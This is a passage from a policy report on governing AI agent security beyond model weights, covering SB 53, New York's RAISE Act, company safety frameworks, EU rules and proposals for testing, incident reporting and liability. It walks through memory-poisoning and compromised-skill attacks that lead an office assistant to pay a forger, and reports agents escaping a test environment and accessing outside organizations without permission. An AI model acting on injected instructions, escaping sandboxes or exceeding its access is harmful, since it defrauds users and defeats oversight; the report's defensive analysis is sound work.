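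SB 53 requires a developer to publish and follow security measures of its own choosing, but it does not set a required level of security. The developer also decides when a model has changed enough to count as "substantially modified", which triggers the duty to publish a new report on the model's risks. A developer may treat adding a major new tool as a substantial modification, but the law does not clearly require it to.

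The law also requires the framework to explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Most of that oversight, such as logs and approval steps, is outside the weights. Large developers must send California's emergency services office a summary of these internal risks, normally every three months.

The incident rules are narrower than the security duty. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines four kinds:

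- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Even the theft of a leading model's weights therefore counts under the first heading only if somebody is hurt. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as committing a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight. Harm from a model combined with other software does not count if the model did not materially contribute to it.

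The Binance theft caused a loss of $6.3 billion, more than six times the limit, and the attackers used an internal AI tool. But people planned and directed the attack, so it would probably not qualify as conduct without human oversight. The law would not apply at all if the tool ran on a model below the training threshold. The duty to report would fall on the model's developer, not on Binance.

New York's RAISE Act now follows California's law closely. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) applies the security duty to the same asset in the same words and lists the same four kinds of incident. New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and requires them to describe their practices "in detail". The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier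 AI Models*, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Both states plan to revisit their rules. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to three definitions each year, but those definitions only determine which models and developers the law covers. New York's new office can recommend changes to any part of its law, though its first report is not due until 2028.

### Company safety frameworks

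Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bases precautions on what a model can do. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, it recommends developers show that neither use of their products nor "theft of model weights" makes a catastrophe significantly more likely. For more dangerous models, it also covers "unauthorized access to or modification of models (including via stolen or modified model weights)". These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet all of them on its own.

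Besides securing weights, the policy addresses damage that a company's own agents or employees could do. When AI systems have extensive access to sensitive assets, it recommends code review, access restrictions and monitoring to prevent sabotage. It also warns that employees may have internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public products. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for security threats.

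Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers weight security as well as sandboxes, code review and blocking classifiers for internal agents. All these measures protect the company's own systems. The capability thresholds in Anthropic's policy do not cover the furniture maker's supplier notes or a skill from a public marketplace.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires an assessment for agents that substantially extend what AI can do, including agents used only inside the company, and for significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model. A powerful new harness could therefore require an assessment even if the weights had not changed. The framework's security controls, however, are mainly meant to prevent theft of the model.

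The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is more like the state laws. It recommends security levels, based on RAND's, for protecting the weights of models with certain dangerous capabilities from theft. The company also reviews the safety of such models before releasing them and before some large internal deployments. These reviews can consider safeguards outside the weights, but the framework has no separate security standard for an agent's memory, tools or skills.

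Companies can change these policies at any time. Anthropic published five versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in less than five months, the fifth by July 8, 2026. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the framework they publish under the law. It also makes changes more visible by requiring developers to explain any material change within 30 days. But Anthropic says it meets the law's specific requirements through separate documents, so violating the *Responsible Scaling Policy* would not automatically violate the law.

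### Rules for ordinary software and guidance for agents

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers more of the outer layers than any other binding law, though it is not specifically about AI. It applies to products with digital elements, which include most software sold in the EU, and requires manufacturers to protect stored data, commands, programs and settings from changes the user has not authorized. If a company sells an agent's harness as a program that customers install, the Act will probably cover the harness, its system prompt and its memory store.

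Manufacturers must assess their products' security risks, and a product changed in a way that affects its compliance or intended purpose can count as a new product. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have also had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. They must give a first warning within 24 hours. Most of the other duties begin on December 11, 2027.

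The Act generally does not cover services that run entirely on a provider's website. Its duties fall on the manufacturer, not on customers such as the furniture maker. It is unclear how the rule on unauthorized changes applies to memory poisoning, where the assistant saves the false entry with its owner's permission.

Voluntary guidance covers more than the law does. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) lists data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from other software. The government has taken the code to ETSI, a European standards body, as the basis for a global standard covering both AI models and AI systems. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), joint advice from the cyber agencies of the US, UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, addresses organizations that run models somebody else developed.

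OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, from December 2025, is the list that most closely matches the attacks on the office assistant. OWASP is a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. This one has separate entries for hijacked goals, misused tools, compromised suppliers, and poisoned memory or context. Developers and deployers can use it to see what to look for, but it does not require them to test for these risks or report them.

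Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from January 2026, is also voluntary. It puts responsibility on organizations that deploy agents, including companies like the furniture maker that the American state laws leave out. It recommends that they limit each agent's tools and access, make particular people accountable, and monitor the agent after release.

US standards work is at an earlier stage. In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, asked the public for information about securing AI agents, and the following month it began an initiative on agent standards. Both projects cover the agent as a system, including the tools it can use, but neither creates a legal duty.

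### Enforcement and proposals in December 2026

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the Commission's powers. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The first serious test of the EU AI Office's powers concerns agents and involves no stolen weights. In incidents revealed over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organizations without permission. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found the voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. Henna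 Virkkunen, a Commission vice-president, said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

The Commission is preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

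Whether the Act applies is disputed, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If that argument succeeds, a provider's duties would extend to the sandbox and network limits around its own agents, even before release, but a business that deploys an agent would have no new duties. If the exemption applies, the Act's rules for models could fail to cover some of the most serious agent incidents because they happened during testing.

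The United States has no equivalent federal law. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). Because the framework would check models before release, it can't cover the notes, tools and skills that customers add later.

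Three major bills were before Congress in early December, and none is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act are mainly about models, and the MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to covering deployed systems, because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which an agent takes through its tools. It would not make deployers liable for those actions.

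### How far each regime reaches

| Regime | Status | What must be secured | What requires a new assessment | Who is responsible | Is tampering outside the weights reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most advanced models | Law, with a voluntary code | The model and its physical infrastructure | Under the code, material changes, including new tools and integrations | The model's provider | Only if it contributes to a serious incident |
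| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Law, with its own timetable | The deployed system | A substantial modification | Mainly the system's provider; also its deployer | Only if it contributes to a serious incident |
| SB 53 | Law | Unreleased weights | A new or substantially modified model | Large developers | Only if it leads to one of the listed incidents |
| RAISE Act | Law from January 1, 2027 | Unreleased weights | A new or substantially modified model | Large developers | Only if it leads to one of the listed incidents |
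| Anthropic's policy | Voluntary | Weights and models; some internal systems | Mainly new capabilities | Anthropic | Not in its capability thresholds |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Voluntary | Mainly the model, against theft | New models, major agents, significant deployment changes | OpenAI | No |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | Voluntary | Weights | Mainly new capabilities | Google DeepMind | No |
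| Cyber Resilience Act | Law, partly in effect | The software product, including data and settings | A substantial modification | The manufacturer | Yes, for exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| UK, Singapore and OWASP guidance | Voluntary | The AI system or agent | Varies | Developers and deployers | No legal duty |

The security duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act mention only model weights. The detailed security measures in the EU code and Google DeepMind's framework also focus mostly on weights. However, the risk assessment provisions in the EU code and OpenAI's framework account for the fact that new tools or a new agent can make an unchanged model more dangerous. The Cyber Resilience Act does not distinguish between weights and other parts of a product.

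Coverage is weakest for reporting. Apart from the Cyber Resilience Act, the binding rules mostly require a report only after serious harm. The two state laws also require one, even without such harm, when a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, but this doesn't cover an outsider who alters a memory store. Most of the rules also make the model developer responsible for reporting, though it may not know about the attack. When Brandt Timber asks why nobody has paid its invoices, the furniture maker can report a fraud to the police. None of the AI-specific rules requires it to tell anyone that its assistant's memory was altered, so the assistant's maker and the maker's other customers may never find out.

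## How security and governance rules could extend beyond weights

A duty to report tampering would close only one gap in the present rules. Policy papers from 2025 and 2026 also propose integrity standards, tests of complete agents, and duties for companies that deploy agents or distribute skills. Many of these proposals cover only the model or the largest developers, so applying them to the furniture maker's supplier notes is an inference.

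### Security levels for integrity

RAND's security levels let a customer ask for "SL3" instead of negotiating a long list of measures, and Banerjee and Aarne want integrity levels that customers can use the same way. They want NIST to cover integrity and secrecy in one voluntary standard, because separate standards would leave companies with competing requirements. The lowest level would come first, and the highest would follow once the necessary technology exists.

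The levels rank attackers by resources, so they would be hard to extend to the outer layers. A harness could withstand a $10 million attack on its maker's servers and still save a false account number from an email that cost nothing to send. Levels for the outer layers would probably have to rank attackers by what they can write to, from strangers who can send text to the agent to employees who can edit the harness.

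This work could also take staff and money away from preventing weight theft. A single standard would reduce this problem, since access controls and insider programs protect code as well as weights. Marketplaces, harness makers and deployers that hold no secret weights would do much of the remaining work. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI do face the tradeoff, however, because they have to protect both their weights and widely used harnesses.

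### Describing and testing the complete agent

Zhang and colleagues propose that every published agent score come with a "Harness Card". The card would list the agent's tools and describe where its code runs, how it builds context and stores memory, when it retries, what it logs, how it checks its work, and which actions need a person's approval. They designed the card for comparing benchmark results, but a buyer or regulator could also use it to see which agent produced a score.

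Gringras calls testing each scaffold configuration a minimum requirement. The study estimated the reliability of a combined safety score at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. That interval is so wide that the score cannot justify a decision to release a model.

Testing every configuration is difficult because there are so many. Eleven models, five harnesses and 20 optional skills, each either installed or not, make about 58 million combinations. The average benefit of testing them may also be small, since the type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in Gringras's results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. But individual models can change a lot even when the average effect is small, so it makes sense to test the combinations that people deploy.

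Requiring everyone to use one standard harness would avoid the problem, but Zhang and colleagues object that any such harness would suit some models better than others, and that companies compete on their harnesses and would resist uniformity. Disclosure has a drawback too, because attackers can learn from a public card which checks to expect. A company could give the full card only to customers and regulators.

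### Duties that grow with an agent's authority

Only the business that deploys an agent knows everything the agent can do there. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse, along with continuous checks and automatic revocation. A law could turn this into duties graded by what the agent can do. An assistant that only drafts replies might need no special precautions, while one that makes payments would need restricted credentials, logs and tests.

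Current practice offers some support for such duties. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) reports that companies in regulated finance gave agents accounts with far broader permissions than any single task required, because their identity systems had no process for narrowing those permissions. EU law would not necessarily correct this. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the AI Act does not require deployers of high-risk systems to anticipate that someone might hijack an agent.

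The main objection is the burden on small firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that rules on AI use can force users to answer technical questions that experts struggle with. They argue that one Texas bill might have required a small business to complete a formal impact assessment if it advertised a job on social media. Existing tools don't make compliance easy either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists what deployers must add to three popular agent toolkits, including records of where data came from and rules about authority.

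Graded duties would spare firms whose agents can do little harm, but not the furniture maker, whose agent can make payments. Compliance would cost the firm much less if its bank offered a restricted key and its harness came with safe defaults, which is a reason to put some of the duty on the bank and the harness maker. Singapore avoids imposing this cost by making its framework for deployers voluntary, but a careless firm can then ignore it.

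New duties could also duplicate existing software law. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that an agent built on another company's model already creates two regulated objects, the model and the system, with separate obligations. CERRE (2025), a European think tank, suggests that giving one party primary responsibility before a product reaches the market can help avoid duplicated compliance, and wants all parties to share information afterward. Regulators could also build on the Cyber Resilience Act, which would be simpler than writing a separate law for agent memory. For instance, they could clarify whether a false note that an agent saved from a stranger's email counts as an unauthorized change.

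### Duties on marketplaces and tool catalogs

A marketplace can protect far more users than a single deployer. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) recommends that marketplaces review both the scripts and the written instructions in every skill, check the software it depends on, and tie names to verified publishers. They should also state what a review establishes, because a catalog that presents scanned skills as vetted "asserts more than a scan supports".

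A mandatory review would still have missed the change AIR made to the web page after its skill passed every scanner. A verified publisher can turn hostile, and strict rules might drive skill authors to sites with no review. Duties that apply after publication may therefore be more valuable, especially since removing a skill from a marketplace leaves users' copies in place. A recall duty, which none of these papers proposes, would require the marketplace to warn everyone who had installed a withdrawn skill and let harnesses disable it automatically. The marketplace would need some record of installations, which would reduce users' privacy.

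### Incident reports and logs

A duty to report tampering before it causes harm would be useful only if the reports contained the right information. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what a report on an attacked agent should contain, including the agent's context, its memory reads and writes, the tools it actually used, the identity behind each tool call, and how much freedom it had in practice. If the furniture maker's assistant paid a forger, the last item would show whether the bookkeeper had approved the payment.

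Such a report is possible only if the deployer still has the logs. The AI Act requires companies to keep logs for high-risk systems for at least six months, but doesn't specify that the logs must record memory writes. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the logs may expire before anyone recognizes an attack that built up slowly. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends keeping logs longer for agents that can make purchases or help with financial decisions. It also recommends that developers and deployers keep a history of changes to the harness code, which would help an investigator tell whether a problem came from a bad update or from a bad note in the agent's memory.

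Complete logs of an office assistant would contain customers' letters, employees' messages and bank details. Ezell and colleagues propose including redacted logs in the incident report and giving investigators the full version only on request. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest replacing free text in standard reports with broad categories that each cover many incidents. *What should AI forget?* (2026) proposes that assistants disclose their default rule for what enters lasting memory and let users change it. These measures reduce the conflict between protecting privacy and investigating incidents but don't remove it, because deleting a customer's message may also delete the evidence of an attack.

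Companies may also hide incidents to protect trade secrets, and an attacker might cause an incident to force a disclosure. Pustozerova and colleagues cite European aviation as evidence that mandatory reporting can work. Its rules require identifying details to be removed and avoid punishing people for reporting. However, aviation authorities deal with a limited number of operators, while millions of small firms may use agents.

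Shared warnings could work faster than formal reports. Banerjee and Aarne want a US center where leading AI developers, data center operators and security agencies exchange information about attacks. If harness makers and marketplaces could join, a warning about one poisoned skill could reach the other firms using it.

### Rules for whole companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. In their example, a company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development would report regularly on new capabilities, dangerous tendencies and the tests it had run. It would also disclose any major decision likely to add substantial capability or risk, including putting an existing model into a new system.

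Regulating whole companies is a good answer to the complaint that AI rules become outdated quickly, because companies change more slowly than their products. A limit on training computation would almost certainly have missed OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones in mathematics and coding. A company-wide rule can also cover harnesses, internal tools and insider threats without defining what counts as a new model.

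A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that there are too few leading AI developers for this to go unnoticed. They concede that their rule would miss dangerous systems made by smaller companies. This gap is especially wide for the outer layers because, although the rule could cover Claude Code and Codex, most skill authors and independent harness makers spend far less than $1 billion.

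### When a change should require a new test

A harness released twice a day has 730 releases a year. Detecting a rise from 17% to 23% in one harmful action takes about 700 runs, so testing every release for that action alone would take about 511,000 runs a year. At an assumed €0.10 per run, this would cost about €51,000 a year, which is far too much for a furniture maker worried about a few invoices. A harness maker with 2,000 customers could run the same tests for about €26 per customer, but it could not test each customer's notes, tools and skills.

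*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a strict alternative in which the agent's credentials would depend on a hash of its model, prompt, tool list and memory. Any change would cancel the credentials until someone authorized the agent again. For the office assistant, even saving a note that an invoice had been paid would cancel the bank key. The paper also considers requiring new authorization only after significant changes in what an agent can do.

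The size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes an aviation rule for software tools used in certifying aircraft. A changed tool needs a new qualification if the change, however small, affects how the tool's output relates to the certification goals. By that standard, deleting one line from the invoice skill matters more than redesigning the whole display. But applying the rule requires knowing what a change does, and with a language model, finding out often requires a test.

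Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes changes that could affect the justification for an agent's authority from changes that turn out to alter what the agent may do. Only the affected evidence has to be reviewed again, and the agent can lose or regain authority as the evidence changes. Shajari tested the design only on simulated financial trading.

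Three triggers would be easier to write into a rule: new permissions, new data access, and failure on a fixed set of baseline tests. The table shows what each would probably catch, assuming that "permissions" covers actions and "data access" covers reading.

| Change | New permissions | New data access | Failed baseline test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant gains a tool for changing payment details at the bank | Catches | Misses | Misses unless a task tempts it to use the tool |
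| The assistant gains access to ten years of old mail | Misses | Catches | Usually misses |
| A skill update deletes the comparison of account numbers | Misses | Misses | Catches if a test invoice has a changed number |
| A bug deletes the model's reasoning after an idle hour | Misses | Misses | Misses unless a test includes an idle hour |
| A remote payment tool changes its code but not its description | Misses | Misses | Catches only if the test checks where the money goes |
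| Someone changes a web page that a skill relies on | Misses | Misses | Catches only if the test runs after the change |
| A forged email changes one supplier's account number in the notes | Misses | Misses | Misses unless the test checks that supplier against an outside record |

The last three changes happen without a new release. A rule that requires tests only for new releases would not cover them, so the firm also needs to test on a fixed schedule.

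*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) proposes a two-stage check that would make frequent testing practical. After each update to a set of tools, a quick screen compares which tools the system finds for a fixed set of requests. A full evaluation follows only if the difference exceeds a limit.

The same approach could work for a whole agent. Every harness release could get 20 runs on an invoice with a changed account number, and 12 releases a year could also get a full test of 700 runs. The total would be 23,000 runs, less than 5% of the original number. If an update made the assistant pay the wrong account 90% of the time, the 20 runs would almost certainly reveal it. If the rate were 2%, they would include at least one wrong payment only about a third of the time. Some of the tests would also have to stay secret, because an attacker who knew the test invoices could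 write a skill that behaved well on them.

### Who should bear the loss from one wrong payment

Suppose the furniture maker's invoice skill comes from a public marketplace. A criminal takes over the skill author's account and publishes an update with an instruction to pay the account number on the invoice. The harness installs the update automatically. When a forged Brandt Timber invoice arrives, the assistant sends €1,840 to the criminal.

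Existing law doesn't make clear who is responsible when an AI agent causes harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it is difficult to trace harm to a particular design choice when developers, application builders, deployers and users all share responsibility. Courts often ask whether a party could have foreseen the harm, but *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that general foreseeability cannot divide the blame among several parties, and proposes using the interaction log as the main evidence. *SoK* (2026), a review of agent skills, found that skill marketplaces rarely assign responsibility when a third-party skill causes harm.

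*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that responsibility fall on whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. It would hold agent providers responsible for missing logs and unsafe automation under their control, and account holders for knowingly overriding required warnings. The table applies this principle to the wrong payment, an example the paper doesn't discuss.

| Party | What it could have done | Case for holding it responsible |
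|---|---|---|
| Model's developer | Train the model to question unfamiliar account numbers | Weak, because it never saw the skill and the instruction looked like a normal procedure |
| Harness maker | Hold skill updates until the customer approves them | Strong if automatic updates were the default |
| Skill author | Protect the publishing account | Strong if the author was careless |
| Marketplace | Require secure logins and warn users quickly | Strong if it already had reports about the update |
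| Furniture maker | Pin the skill and use a restricted bank key | Strong if it overrode a warning, weaker if it accepted the defaults |

On these facts, the harness maker bears the most responsibility after the criminal, because one safer default would have protected all its customers. *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk from the nonprofit The Future Society, assigns particular responsibility to model providers because of their expertise and resources. That reasoning is stronger for risks that come from the model, or where the same company makes both the model and the harness.

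A Colorado law divides liability among developers and deployers according to their share of the fault. As *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) explains, it applies to discrimination claims over important automated decisions, so it would not cover this payment, but a similar rule could. Suppose a court assigned 60% of the fault to the criminal, 20% to the harness maker, 10% to the marketplace and 10% to the furniture maker. If each party paid only its own share and nobody found the criminal, the furniture maker would recover 30% of its loss, or €552. If the law let it collect the criminal's share from the harness maker and the marketplace, it would recover 90%, or €1,656.

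Few firms would go to court over either sum. But if the same update cost 2,000 firms €1,840 each, the total would be €3.68 million, enough to justify a joint claim and give the harness maker a reason to change its defaults. The firms would first have to learn they shared the problem, so liability depends partly on incident reporting. *Delegation Rights* also suggests that high-risk agent providers might have to carry insurance or post a bond, which would help if the responsible company couldn't pay.

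### Agents built on openly released weights

After openly releasing a model, the developer has no secret copies to guard and can't withdraw the model, see how people use it or send every user a safer version. A rule that makes the developer report incidents would therefore miss most incidents with such models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's regular disclosures would give a regulator little information about what happened after release.

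The developer still decides whether to release the weights. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that existing tests, mostly designed for closed models, don't account for the particular risks of open ones. They proposed a set of more suitable approaches and reviewed 37 families of open models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met the first four, and most met none. A rule requiring such tests would have to apply before publication, because a developer can't recall published weights after a bad result.

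Once a model's weights are public, policy can act only on the outer layers and the services that agents use. Duties on harness makers, marketplaces and deployers apply equally to open models, and they can protect an honest firm from a poisoned skill. They offer little protection against someone who wants to misuse the model, because that person can write a new harness without the checks.

If dangerous abilities spread widely, Ball and Ramakrishnan expect pressure to restrict who may possess powerful models. They warn that such restrictions would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international cooperation. They would prefer heavy investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. The furniture maker could apply the same idea on a small scale by using a bank key that can pay only registered suppliers. The assistant could not then use that key to pay the forger's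 account, whether it ran on an open or a closed model.
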